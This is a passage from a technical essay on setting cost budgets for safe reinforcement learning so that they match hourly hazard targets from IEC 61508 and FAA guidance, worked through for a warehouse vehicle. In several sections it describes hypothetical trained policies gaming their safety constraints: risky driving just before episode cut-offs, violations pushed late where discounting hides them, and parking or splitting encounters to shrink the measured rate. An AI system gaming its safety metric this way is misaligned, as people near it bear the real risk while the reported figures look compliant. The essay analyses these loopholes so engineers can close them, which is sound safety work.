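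Training can make the effect much larger, because dangerous driving in the last 2 seconds of each episode goes unpenalized. Pardo and colleagues expect an agent with a fixed horizon to take more risks near the end, and they construct several cases. In one, a car waits behind a slow queue and has to reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time. Waiting is clearly better when plenty of time is left, and overtaking becomes worthwhile only as the deadline approaches. An agent given the remaining time as an input learned to choose accordingly. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot had 300 time steps to hop as far as possible. When it was also given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have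 fallen if the simulation had continued.

In about one episode in thirty, somebody is near the warehouse vehicle at the cut-off. If the policy could observe the time left in the episode and learned to drive straight at that person just before the cut-off, it would set up a violation every three hours of simulated driving. The simulator would record none of them, because each episode would end before the violation occurred. This is a worst case, since training only favours such behaviour if it earns some reward.

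A terminal cost can account for violations that would have happened soon after the cut-off. When time runs out, the simulator can make the vehicle brake as hard as possible for a few more seconds and add a cost of 1 if it still comes too close to somebody. If the cost is latched, the simulator should add this cost only if no violation has already occurred in the episode. The check is slightly too strict, because steering might have avoided some of these violations, and it misses any danger that takes longer than the extra seconds to develop.

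### True ends and time limits

Most algorithms start learning from an episode before it ends. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate the cost-to-go, the total cost still to come from a given state. At each step they move this estimate towards a target, which is the cost just incurred plus the estimated cost-to-go of the next state. At the last step, they need a rule for what cost-to-go to use after the episode ends.

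Pardo and colleagues argue that the rule should depend on why the episode ended. They write it for rewards, and for costs it becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the episode truly ended}\\ c + \gamma\,\hat V_c(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time ran out,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the step, $s'$ the next state and $\hat V_c$ the critic's estimate. A collision that destroys the vehicle is a true end, since nothing can follow it. The end of the sixth minute isn't, because a real vehicle would drive on. Code that treats the time limit as a true end teaches the critic that any state may be followed by nothing at all, so it underestimates the cost-to-go everywhere.

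The correction made a large difference in their experiments with rewards. The one-legged robot, trained on episodes of only 200 steps with an estimated value added at each time-out, kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested the same correction on other simulated walkers and also found significant improvements, particularly in tasks where the agent often reached the 1,000-step limit. An estimated cost-to-go can serve as a terminal cost without a separate braking test, but its accuracy depends on the critic, which cannot estimate the cost of violations reliably if its training data contain almost none.

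If the time limit is part of the real task, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input instead. Without it, the agent can't distinguish being in a position with five minutes left from being in the same position with five seconds left, although the cost still to come is different. The warehouse vehicle shouldn't have this input because its deadline exists only in the simulator, and an engineer would have to make up a value for the remaining time on a real shift.

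Adding a cost-to-go at the cut-off also changes the budget, because the constraint now covers an endless run instead of a six-minute one. Without discounting, this constraint is impossible to meet at any constant hazard rate above zero, because the vehicle will eventually commit a violation, which makes the expected latched cost 1. The engineer must therefore choose between a fixed horizon without discounting, for which $\delta=\lambda T$ is correct, and an endless run with discounting, which needs a different formula.

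Implementations may cut episodes into shorter pieces than their descriptions suggest. Mestres and colleagues simulate episodes of 10 seconds, but their algorithm collects only 24 or 32 steps from each simulated robot between updates, which is 0.24 to 0.64 seconds. It sets the cost-to-go at the end of each piece to zero, so the training signal for an action doesn't include a violation that the action causes a second later. For the drone, the cost also rises slightly when the drone is heading for an obstacle it would reach within half a second, which provides some warning.

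### Budgets for discounted costs

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a violation at step $t$ adds $\gamma^t$ to the total. Under a latched cost, the expected discounted total is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t c_t\right] = \delta\,\varphi, \qquad \varphi = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\gamma^{t}\mid \text{first violation at step } t\right].$$

The number $\varphi$ is the average weight of a violation. It depends on when violations happen, which the hourly target doesn't specify, so an engineer has to assume something about their timing to get a budget.

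The usual assumption is that violations are equally likely at every step. If the expected cost of each step is $r$, the discounted total is a geometric series:

$$d_\gamma = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r = r\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

Ma and colleagues use this formula for two tasks from Safety Gym. They wanted at most 10% of steps to be dangerous, with a cost of 1 for each dangerous step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They state the assumption that the costs occur uniformly, drop the negligible term $\gamma^N$, and obtain

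$$d_\gamma \approx \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10 .$$

The undiscounted budget would be 100 dangerous steps per episode. Applying a budget of 100 to the discounted total would have had no effect, because that total can't exceed 100 even if every step is dangerous. Applying the common budget of 25 to the discounted total would still have some effect, but would allow 25% of steps to be dangerous instead of 2.5%.

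Some algorithms use both totals. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a critic estimates discounted cost-to-go, while the rule that adjusts the penalty weight may use the actual costs of recent episodes. At the settings above, a budget of 25 is ten times looser as a limit on discounted cost-to-go than as a limit on actual episode costs.

For the warehouse vehicle with a latched cost, $r$ is the permitted risk per step, $1.39\times10^{-11}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 7,200 steps, $\gamma^N$ is practically zero and the budget is

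$$d_\gamma = \frac{1.39\times10^{-11}}{0.01} = 1.39\times10^{-9}.$$

If the engineer keeps the undiscounted budget of $10^{-7}$, the permitted risk per step rises to $10^{-9}$, or $7.2\times10^{-5}$ violations per hour. That is 72 times the target and too high even for SIL 1, whose upper limit is $10^{-5}$ per hour.

A discounted total has the same expected value as an undiscounted total over an episode that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions this interpretation for a closely related quantity, the discounted probability of reaching a safe region. With $\gamma=0.99$, the random episode lasts 100 steps on average, which is 5 seconds at 20 Hz. Six minutes is 72 times as long, which explains the factor of 72. Discounting therefore has much the same effect on the budget as cutting the episode to 5 seconds, and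 $\lambda T$ with $T$ equal to 5 seconds does give $1.39\times10^{-9}$.

| $\gamma$ (illustrative vehicle, 20 Hz) | Average random horizon | Weight of a violation at step 1,000 | Weight at the last step | Latched budget, $d_\gamma$ | $10^{-7}$ is too loose by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 s | $4.3\times10^{-5}$ | $4\times10^{-32}$ | $1.39\times10^{-9}$ | 72 |
| 0.999 | 50 s | 0.37 | $7\times10^{-4}$ | $1.39\times10^{-8}$ | 7.2 |
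| 0.9999 | 500 s | 0.90 | 0.49 | $7.13\times10^{-8}$ | 1.4 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | $10^{-7}$ | 1 |

The budgets in the table are for an episode that stops after six minutes. If the algorithm adds an estimated cost-to-go at the cut-off, the total covers an endless run and the formula becomes $r/(1-\gamma)$. The two formulas agree at $\gamma=0.99$ but can differ widely when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and episodes are short. For 60-second episodes at $\gamma=0.9999$, the budget is $1.57\times10^{-8}$ without the cost-to-go and $1.39\times10^{-7}$ with it. An engineer who doesn't know how the code handles time-outs could therefore be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction.

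The discount factor also depends on the control frequency. At 20 Hz, $\gamma=0.99$ halves the weight of a cost about every 3.4 seconds. At 100 Hz the same number halves it every 0.7 seconds. To preserve the decay in real time when the step changes from $\Delta t$ to $\Delta t'$, the engineer should set

$$\gamma' = \gamma^{\Delta t'/\Delta t},$$

which is the rule that Metelli and colleagues apply to repeated actions. For the vehicle at 100 Hz, $\gamma' = 0.99^{0.2} = 0.998$, and the latched budget stays within half a percent of $1.39\times10^{-9}$. With $\gamma$ left at 0.99, the correct budget would be $2.8\times10^{-10}$, so the old one would be five times too loose.

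### Violations that come late

The uniform formula gives the right hourly rate only if violations are spread evenly over the episode. A violation at step 1,000, which is 50 seconds into the vehicle's episode, has a weight of $4.3\times10^{-5}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Even the corrected budget of $1.39\times10^{-9}$ would allow such a violation in one of every 31,000 episodes, about 320 times the target rate. From step 2,030 (102 seconds) onwards, a violation weighs less than the budget, so a policy could commit one that late in every episode and still satisfy the constraint.

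The vehicle would need to track elapsed time to exploit this systematically. Without doing so, it could still learn something similar, such as a route that reaches the crowded aisle last. The late hazards described above, such as warm brakes, would also count for almost nothing, even in episodes long enough to include them.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study the same shrinkage in the probability of success, which they require to stay above a minimum. Their example is also a warehouse vehicle, which must reach a loading dock without hitting anyone. A run that succeeds after $T$ steps contributes only $\gamma^T to the discounted estimate of that probability. They conclude that tuning $\gamma$ alone can't remove the effect over long horizons, and introduce a compensation factor, the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs,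 which plays the same role as $\varphi$ above. Discounting errs on the safe side in their setting because it makes a good policy look less reliable than it is, but when the discounted quantity is the probability of a violation, it makes a bad policy look safer than it is.

An engineer could measure $\varphi$ in the same way early in training, while violations are still common, by recording the step at which each one occurs, and then set the budget to $\delta\varphi$. Training may shift violations to later steps, so the engineer would need to re-measure $\varphi$ regularly, but at the target rate there would be too few violations to do so.

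It seems better to apply the constraint at other states as well as the starting state. Ma and colleagues require the discounted cost-to-go to stay within the budget from every state where that is possible, and their algorithm enforces this on states drawn from stored experience. If the limit held at every step of an episode, late violations would no longer count for little, because each one is close to some state at which the limit applies. With their numbers, an episode could then contain at most about 110 dangerous steps on average, close to the intended 100. In their tests, 6.4% and 6.1% of steps were dangerous with their algorithm, compared with 9.8% to 16.7% for three standard algorithms.

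For the warehouse vehicle, a limit in every state would be too strict. The risk over the next 5 seconds is inevitably higher when someone has just stepped into the aisle than when the aisle is empty, and an hourly target permits this. A limit on the average cost-to-go over all the states the vehicle visits would be closer to the requirement. Over a long run, that average is $r/(1-\gamma)$ regardless of how the violations are spread.

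### A guarantee that holds for any timing

Mestres and colleagues work out in an appendix how much a discounted constraint guarantees if nothing is known about when violations occur. Their constraint is the one with a credit of $\delta/N$ per step, where $N$ is the number of steps, and they require its discounted total to be at most zero. In terms of $U_t$, which is 1 if the state at step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, this means

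$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t U_t\right] \le \frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t .$$

No step has a weight below $\gamma^{N-1}$, so dividing the left side by $\gamma^{N-1}$ gives at least the expected number of unsafe steps. That number is in turn at least the probability of any violation. Together these steps give

$$\Pr(\text{any violation}) \le \delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{N}}{N(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{N-1}} .$$

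Without discounting, $\kappa = 1$ and the constraint reduces to the strict count budget of Chen and colleagues. With discounting, the excess over $\delta$ is at most

$$\frac{\delta\,(N-1)(1-\gamma)}{2\,\gamma^{N-1}},$$

which goes to zero in proportion to $1-\gamma$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, for a fixed number of steps.

The bound is useful only when $\gamma$ is very close to 1. For the warehouse vehicle with $\gamma=0.99999$, the excess is at most 3.9% of $\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa$ is about $4\times10^{29}$, so the bound on the probability is far above 1 and therefore uninformative. It is also uninformative for the robots in the paper, which trained with $\gamma=0.99$ on 10-second episodes. At 50 decisions a second, $\kappa$ is about 30, which turns the humanoid's limit of 0.1 into a bound of 3. For the drone, at 100 decisions a second, $\kappa$ is about 2,300. Mestres and colleagues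 acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. One reason is that their implementation averages the cost-to-go over all steps, so a late violation adds much more to the measured cost than the bound has to assume.

They also give a correction that restores the guarantee at any discount factor. It replaces the credit per step, $\delta/N$, with

$$\frac{\delta}{N\kappa} = \frac{\delta\,\gamma^{N-1}(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{N}} .$$

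The discounted sum of these credits over the episode is $\delta\gamma^{N-1}$. The correction therefore amounts to treating every violation as if it happened at the last step, where discounting gives it the least weight. For the warehouse vehicle at $\gamma=0.99$, this gives a budget of $4\times10^{-39}$, smaller than any number single-precision arithmetic can store at full accuracy. Mestres and colleagues describe the corrected constraint as more conservative, and at this setting no learning algorithm could distinguish the budget from zero.

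*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) contains a similar result in qualitative form. According to the paper, for any risk level there is a discount factor close enough to 1 and a horizon short enough that a discounted cost limit also limits the probability of any violation. Part of the argument is described in the paper as heuristic.

An engineer can avoid most of this by not discounting the constraint. An episode of fixed length has a finite total cost, so the cost can use $\gamma=1$ even if the reward uses 0.99. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, often became unstable at $\gamma=1$ if the agent had no clock, and did much better with one. But a clock brings back the incentive to take risks at the end of the episode, so it needs the terminal braking check. Alternatively, the critic can keep using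 discounted costs to guide individual actions, while the rule that sets the penalty weight compares each episode's undiscounted total cost with $10^{-7}$. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a way to give the policy the undiscounted total as well, by including in the state a running sum of costs that starts at minus the budget and becomes positive when the episode exceeds the budget.

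## Time spent outside hazardous situations

The illustrative vehicle can break its separation requirement only when somebody is nearby, which happens for an average of 120 seconds per hour. Its hazard rate is therefore well above the hourly average during those seconds and zero the rest of the time. The hourly target limits only the average, so an engineer who trains the policy with people nearby for a different share of the time needs a different budget.

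### Rates that vary within an episode

When the hazard rate varies, its integral replaces $\lambda T$ in the formula for $\delta$:

$$\delta = 1-\exp\!\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right).$$

The probability depends on the area under the rate curve, not on its shape. Let $\lambda_h$ be the vehicle's hazard rate during an encounter. The area is then $\lambda_h$ multiplied by the hours spent in encounters. These hours make up a fraction $f$ of operating time, so the average rate is

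$$\lambda = f\,\lambda_h .$$

With $f = 1/30$, the target of $10^{-6}$ per hour becomes $3\times10^{-5}$ per exposed hour. An encounter lasts 10 seconds, or 1/360 of an hour, which gives a limit of $8.3\times10^{-8}$ per encounter. Dividing the hourly target by the 12 encounters in an hour gives the same number.

Individual episodes differ widely from this average. If encounters arrive independently, 30% of six-minute episodes contain none and carry no risk, while an episode with three encounters has a permitted risk of $2.5\times10^{-7}$. The mean over all episodes is still $10^{-7}$.

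The shape of the hazard curve starts to matter when an engineer splits a run into shorter episodes. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an undated article on aviation safety calculations, describes a hazard that occurs only if three components fail on the same ten-hour flight. Each component works at takeoff and has a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, so the probability is about $(10^{-3})^3 = 10^{-9}$, with most of the danger late in the flight. A single component with a constant failure rate of $10^{-10}$ per hour gives the same probability per flight. Ten one-hour simulations of that single component would give the correct total of $10^{-9}$, but ten that each begin with three working components would give only $10^{-11}$, a hundred times too low.

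Using the factor $f$ makes the limit during an encounter 30 times looser, so an engineer needs good evidence for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe enough, restricts such factors. Applicants should usually assume a probability of 1 for meeting a condition that the aircraft's design allows for, such as landing in very poor visibility. The guidance accepts lower probabilities for some conditions, and applicants can propose others if they have data. They must also ensure that the condition and the system failure are independent, or account for the dependence.

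For the illustrative vehicle, the cautious choice is $f=1$, which keeps the limit at $10^{-6}$ per hour even during encounters. A policy that meets this limit would meet its target even in a warehouse that was crowded all day. A policy that just meets the looser limit would miss the target if the warehouse got busier, and twice as many encounters would mean $2\times10^{-6}$ violations per hour.

### Which budget goes with which training set

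The table gives the latched budget for several ways of training the illustrative vehicle.

| Training set | Encounters per episode | Latched budget |
|---|---|---|
| Six-minute missions | 1.2 on average | $10^{-7}$ |
| Eight-hour shifts | 96 on average | $8\times10^{-6}$ |
| Encounters only, 10 s each | 1 | $8.3\times10^{-8}$ |
| 10-second clips, half of them encounters | 0.5 on average | $4.2\times10^{-8}$ |

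A budget from one row is wrong for another. The shift budget is 96 times too loose if the engineer applies it to single encounters, and the encounter budget is 96 times too strict for whole shifts. The mistake is easy to overlook with six-minute missions, because a mission happens to contain about one encounter, so the mission budget is only 20% too loose for encounters.

A separate mistake is to use the right episode length with the wrong rate. Multiplying $10^{-6}$ per hour by a 10-second encounter gives $2.8\times10^{-9}$, which is 30 times too strict because it treats the encounter as an average 10 seconds of operation. Multiplying $\lambda_h$, the rate during encounters, by a six-minute mission gives $3\times10^{-6}$, which is 30 times too loose. Similarly, a policy with $3\times10^{-5}$ violations per simulated hour just meets the target if the simulator runs only encounters, even though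 that rate is 30 times $10^{-6}$ per hour.

Training on encounters alone saves 97% of the simulated time. It also reduces the discounting problem, because at $\gamma=0.99$ a violation at the last step of a 200-step encounter still keeps 13% of its weight. However, the policy's earlier driving determines how an encounter begins. If every simulated encounter starts at 1 m/s but the vehicle normally arrives at 2 m/s, the risk is measured on an easier task. Such training also doesn't reward a policy for choosing an emptier aisle, which would reduce the hourly rate just as careful braking would.

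### Oversampling dangerous encounters

Some encounters are much more dangerous than others, and an engineer may want the policy to practise them more often than they occur. Suppose a person steps out from between two racks in one encounter out of 1,000, but the simulator stages this in half of its encounters. To recover the real average, the engineer multiplies each cost by the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\text{real frequency of encounters of kind } k}{\text{frequency of kind } k \text{ in training}} .$$

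A violation then adds 0.002 to the cost when somebody steps out and 1.998 in an ordinary encounter, and the budget stays at $8.3\times10^{-8}$. Rewards need the same weights, or the policy will learn to drive as if people stepped out as often as they do in training.

Without the weights, the budget is too strict for the staged encounters and too loose for the ordinary ones. A policy might have a violation probability of $5\times10^{-5}$ when somebody steps out and $2\times10^{-8}$ otherwise. Its real average is $7\times10^{-8}$ per encounter, which is within budget, but its unweighted training average is $2.5\times10^{-5}$, or 300 times the budget. A second policy might never commit a violation when somebody steps out, but have a violation probability of $1.6\times10^{-7}$ in ordinary encounters. Its training average is $8\times10^{-8}$, so it passes, although its real rate is nearly twice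 the budget.

The weights are accurate only if the frequencies used to set them are accurate. If people actually step out in one encounter out of 200, the first policy's real average is $2.7\times10^{-7}$, more than three times the limit. Fixed weights also require that the kind of encounter in the simulator not depend on how the vehicle drives.

### Flight phases and the FAA's division by one hour

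Aircraft engineers disagree about how to average a risk that exists for only part of a flight. MathPages describes a catastrophic system failure whose hazard rate is $2\times10^{-8}$ per hour in the first 30 minutes and zero afterwards. The probability of failure is $10^{-8}$ per flight, however long the flight lasts. Dividing by the duration gives $10^{-9}$ per flight hour on ten-hour flights, which equals the usual limit for catastrophic failures. On two-hour flights it gives $5\times10^{-9}$, five times the limit.

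Under paragraph 7.6.1.4 of the FAA guidance AC 25.1309-1B, when a failure condition arises only in certain phases or operations, applicants should apply the limit to each flight instead of averaging the risk over the mean flight duration. To express the result per flight hour, they divide the probability per flight by one hour.

| The same system | 10-hour flights | 2-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
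| Probability per flight | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Averaged over all flight hours | $10^{-9}$ | $5\times10^{-9}$ |
| FAA rule | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Per exposed hour | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Chance of a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours | 1% | 5% |

The argument for averaging starts from the last row. According to MathPages, the original aim was that each system should have less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. With flights of $T_F$ hours there are $10^7/T_F$ flights in that time, so a probability $P$ per flight has to satisfy

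$$\frac{10^7}{T_F}\,P < \frac{1}{100}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{P}{T_F} < 10^{-9}\text{ per hour}.$$

The underlying measure is deaths per passenger-mile. Large airliners cruise at similar speeds, so hours can stand in for miles. An aircraft on two-hour flights takes off five times as often as one on ten-hour flights to cover the same distance, so the same fault causes five times as many catastrophes per mile.

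The FAA guidance gives little reasoning for its rule beyond the objection to averaging. A plausible defence is that a long, safe cruise doesn't make the takeoff safer, and a passenger faces the takeoff risk once per flight whatever the distance. The guidance's history of the limit partly supports averaging. British regulators began with about one severe accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems, and divided the result among a hundred possible failure conditions. This gave $10^{-9}$ as an average over flight hours. However, the FAA insists that its numbers are not accident-rate goals.

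The introduction to Appendix F of the guidance repeats the division by one hour, but the appendix's detailed steps use the integral formula above to find the probability per flight, then divide it by the average flight duration. These steps allow the failure rate to be zero in some phases and make no exception to the final division for them. The guidance defines the average probability per flight hour as the expected occurrences over the life of all aircraft of a type divided by their total hours, which also gives $10^{-9}$ for the ten-hour flights.

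MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* criticizes the FAA's version. Its author, who claims to have helped write a recent update to the industry's guidance on these calculations, says that an expert group deliberately dropped a similar exception in 2002 and that the FAA's revival of it departs from the European method. This is one critic's view, but readers can check an error the article identifies. For a part that may have failed unnoticed before the flight, the appendix describes adding the probabilities for all $N$ flights and dividing by $N$, but its formula divides the probability for a single flight by $N$. Suppose such a part fails with probability $10^{-6}$ on each flight and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 flights. The probability that it is in a failed state averages $5\times10^{-4}$ over those flights. The printed formula, applied to the last flight before the inspection,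 gives $10^{-6}$, which is 500 times too low.

Averaging seems the better rule for an hourly target that describes a fleet, because it counts the events across the fleet. A limit per flight suits a requirement to protect each passenger on each takeoff. The FAA's conversion would not transfer well to the illustrative vehicle, because the hourly limit would depend on the length of a mission. If each six-minute mission counted as a flight, the limit would be $10^{-6}$ per mission, or $10^{-5}$ per hour, which is ten times the target. If each mission were an eight-hour shift, the limit would be $1.25\times10^{-7}$ per hour, an eighth of the target.

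Published data don't always convert consistently between flights and hours either. The FAA lists rejected takeoffs only per flight, at $1.5\times10^{-4}$, but gives some other events in both units. Its two figures for a lavatory fire imply an average flight of 1.7 hours, while those for exceeding the maximum operating speed imply 6.7 hours. The two pairs of figures presumably come from different sets of flights, so an engineer should not apply one conversion factor to the whole list.

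### Targets per demand

IEC 61508 also has targets without a unit of time, for safety functions that seldom have to act. A demand is an event or condition that requires the function to act, such as excessive pressure in a tank. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces these bands:

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | In other words, one failure in |
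|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to below $10^{-1}$ | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to below $10^{-2}$ | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to below $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to below $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

An engineer converts a probability of failure per demand into an hourly rate by multiplying it by the number of demands per hour. At one demand per 10,000 hours, each per-demand band becomes the hourly band of the same level. Since 10,000 hours is a little over a year, this agrees with the dividing line between the two kinds of target, which is about one demand a year. If each encounter of the illustrative vehicle is a demand, there are 12 an hour, or about 105,000 a year. Even one failure in 100,000 demands, the best performance that can be claimed under the per-demand table, would then mean a violation every 8,300 hours,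 which is 120 times the target rate.

The multiplication assumes that each demand can fail separately, which isn't true of a fault that stays hidden. Vatn's lecture notes on reliability, *TPK4120* (2022), show that the average probability that a regularly tested component is in a failed state is approximately half the product of the rate of hidden failures and the test interval. If the vehicle's laser scanner fails unnoticed at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour and technicians test it every 1,000 hours, this probability is $5\times10^{-4}$. With one demand a year, the rate of dangerous events would be $5.7\times10^{-8}$ per hour.

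With 12 encounters an hour, the same calculation gives $6\times10^{-3}$ events per hour, although the scanner fails only once in a million hours. The calculation counts every encounter between a failure and the next test, about 6,000 on average, as a separate event. In practice, the first or second would probably reveal the fault. If only the first event after each failure counts, the rate is close to $10^{-6}$ per hour. Vatn explains the hourly measure in the same way, reasoning that when demands are frequent, one will most likely arrive before anyone can bring the equipment to a safe state, so almost every dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event.

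The standard's probability of failure on demand is the average fraction of time in which the function is unable to act, whether or not a demand arrives. This is also not quite what a simulator measures. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* points out that continuously running software can score zero on this measure and still respond wrongly to a demand. However, a note in the standard includes failures caused by the demand itself, which are closer to a policy braking too late. For a trained policy, the useful measure is the probability of a violation in an encounter. An engineer can calculate an hourly rate from this probability and the number of encounters per hour.

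### Tolerable perception errors in automated cars

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle et al., 2022) uses the same product for automated cars. MTBF is the mean time between failures, in this case collisions, and is the inverse of the hazard rate. A perception error, such as failing to detect a car ahead, causes a collision only in a potentially dangerous traffic situation. The model therefore multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in such a situation, then adds up the results over driving speeds and types of error.

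The situation probabilities come from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. The worked case covers missed detections severe enough to cause serious or fatal injury. A situation counted as dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or if the following car could reach it within 5 seconds. The last column of the table is the error rate that would meet a target of $10^{-6}$ collisions per hour if the car always drove at that speed.

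| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Tolerable misses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | $5.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | $8.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| All speeds | 100% | 19.9% | $5.0\times10^{-6}$ |

The tolerable error rate over all speeds is thus five times the collision target, because only a fifth of the errors fall in situations where they matter. (The paper prints this fraction once as 0.176, but its results use 0.199.)

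The model depends on errors being independent of dangerous situations. If misses occurred only in dangerous situations, for example because of spray from the car ahead, the real collision rate would be five times the target. Oboril and colleagues warn that an automated car may get into more or fewer dangerous situations than the human drivers in the recordings. They also found that the distribution of speeds changed considerably with each recording they added, so even 150 hours of recordings were not representative of German motorways.

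The result of Oboril and colleagues' test with a real detector also depends on how they counted errors. In 1.4 hours of recordings from another dataset, an academic object detector had three severe misses that lasted 17 video frames in total. Their model treats every frame as a new situation, which gives 12.1 misses an hour and a collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would give a collision about every 2.3 hours. They recognise the problem and plan to include the duration of errors in a later model. They used this detector only to illustrate the method, and three misses are too few for a reliable rate.

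### How a policy can exploit the denominator

A policy can lower its violation rate by causing fewer violations or by increasing the rate's denominator. Suppose the illustrative vehicle's policy causes $2\times10^{-6}$ violations per hour while working. If the vehicle parks in an empty bay for half of each hour, its rate per operating hour falls to $10^{-6}$ and it meets the target, although it drives no more carefully. The people around it are safer in each hour, but only because it does half the work. If the warehouse buys a second vehicle to deliver the remaining pallets, the total returns to $2\times10^{-6}$ violations per hour.

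The reward for deliveries discourages parking but may not prevent it. If the training algorithm keeps raising its penalty until the cost is within budget, the agent may learn to stop working because that is the easiest way to meet the budget. Averaging over hours is easier to defend when the extra hours are useful, as in the aviation example, where the long cruise also lowers the hourly rate but carries passengers towards their destination.

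A limit per exposed hour removes the incentive to park, but it rewards the vehicle for staying near people longer than necessary. Suppose the vehicle has a violation probability of $1.67\times10^{-7}$ in each 10-second encounter. This is a rate of $6\times10^{-5}$ per exposed hour, twice the limit. If the vehicle then stands still beside the person for another 10 seconds, at negligible risk, the rate halves and meets the limit. With 12 encounters an hour, it still causes $2\times10^{-6}$ violations per hour of operation. Widening the definition of "nearby" can also lower the rate without any change in driving, because more safe time then counts as exposed. The values of $f$ and $\lambda_h$ must therefore come from the same definition.

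Limits per encounter or per delivery don't depend on elapsed time. The previous section's credit for each hour of operation works for them too. If $D$ is the number of hours, encounters or deliveries and $c$ is the permitted number of violations for each, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{violations}] - c\,\mathbb{E}[D] \le 0 .$$

Each choice of $D$ leaves something else uncontrolled. The table assumes one delivery per six-minute mission.

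| Limit for the illustrative vehicle | A way to comply without safer driving | What the limit doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ per operating hour | Park in an empty bay | Violations per pallet |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ per exposed hour | Wait beside people | Hours spent near people |
| $8.3\times10^{-8}$ per encounter | Split one encounter into several | Encounters per hour |
| $10^{-7}$ per completed delivery | Favour short, easy deliveries | Deliveries per hour |

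A limit per delivery suits an operator who has a fixed number of pallets to move, since the policy gains nothing by parking. But if the vehicle doubles its pace to 20 deliveries an hour without changing the risk of each, its hourly rate doubles to $2\times10^{-6}$. Someone who works in the aisles all day would then face twice the intended risk. Violations during failed deliveries also have to count, or the policy could keep a violation out of the count by abandoning the pallet.

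A limit per encounter applies where the danger arises, but it does not restrict how often the vehicle meets people. A policy could take a shortcut past the canteen, double its encounters to 24 an hour and still comply. It could also back away from a person until the encounter counted as over and then return, turning one encounter into two.

Constrained reinforcement learning can handle several budgets at once, so the engineer can impose both the hourly limit and the encounter limit. Parking doesn't change the risk per encounter, and neither the shortcut nor splitting encounters reduces the number of violations per hour. A policy that parked half the time and split every encounter in two could still meet both limits at twice the permitted risk per working hour. Requiring a minimum number of deliveries per hour would stop it from parking, and requiring the vehicle to stay away for, say, 30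 seconds before a new encounter counts would make splitting much harder.

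## A full conversion from an hourly target, and the check in reverse

A published conversion for Pai's neural network, which spots no-entry signs, turns an hourly target into a per-decision limit. This is a perception example rather than a reinforcement learning one, since the network labels camera images, chooses no actions and has no cost budget. The arithmetic is still close to the warehouse vehicle's because a sign, like a person in an aisle, appears only occasionally and then stays in view for many decisions.

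### From a flight hour to a single image

The network belongs to a braking aid that warns the pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) is the original safety assessment, which Pai revises. The pilots should notice the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows $10^{-3}$ per flight hour, a thousand times the vehicle's target.

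| What the limit covers | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or false warning, from any cause | $10^{-3}$ | per flight hour |
| Failure of the network to detect signs | $4\times10^{-4}$ | per flight |
| The same, after allowing for two signs per flight | $2\times10^{-4}$ | per flight in Pai's text, but see below |
| Failure to detect a sign in one image | 0.124, tightened to 0.1 | per image |

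The first step changes the unit and divides the total among several causes. An average flight lasts four hours, so $10^{-3}$ per flight hour is $4\times10^{-3}$ per flight. The network's share seems to be a tenth of that, though Pai takes the figure from the earlier assessment without showing its derivation.

In the second step, Pai halves the limit because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average. He still labels the result, $2\times10^{-4}$, "per flight", but dividing a limit per flight by signs per flight gives a limit per sign. If $2\times10^{-4}$ covered a whole flight, each of the two signs could have only $10^{-4}$. The rest of his calculation deals with a single sign, so the numbers fit if the limit is per sign. Pai also gives the four-hour flight as a reason for the halving, but a limit already per flight needs no further correction for the flight's length.

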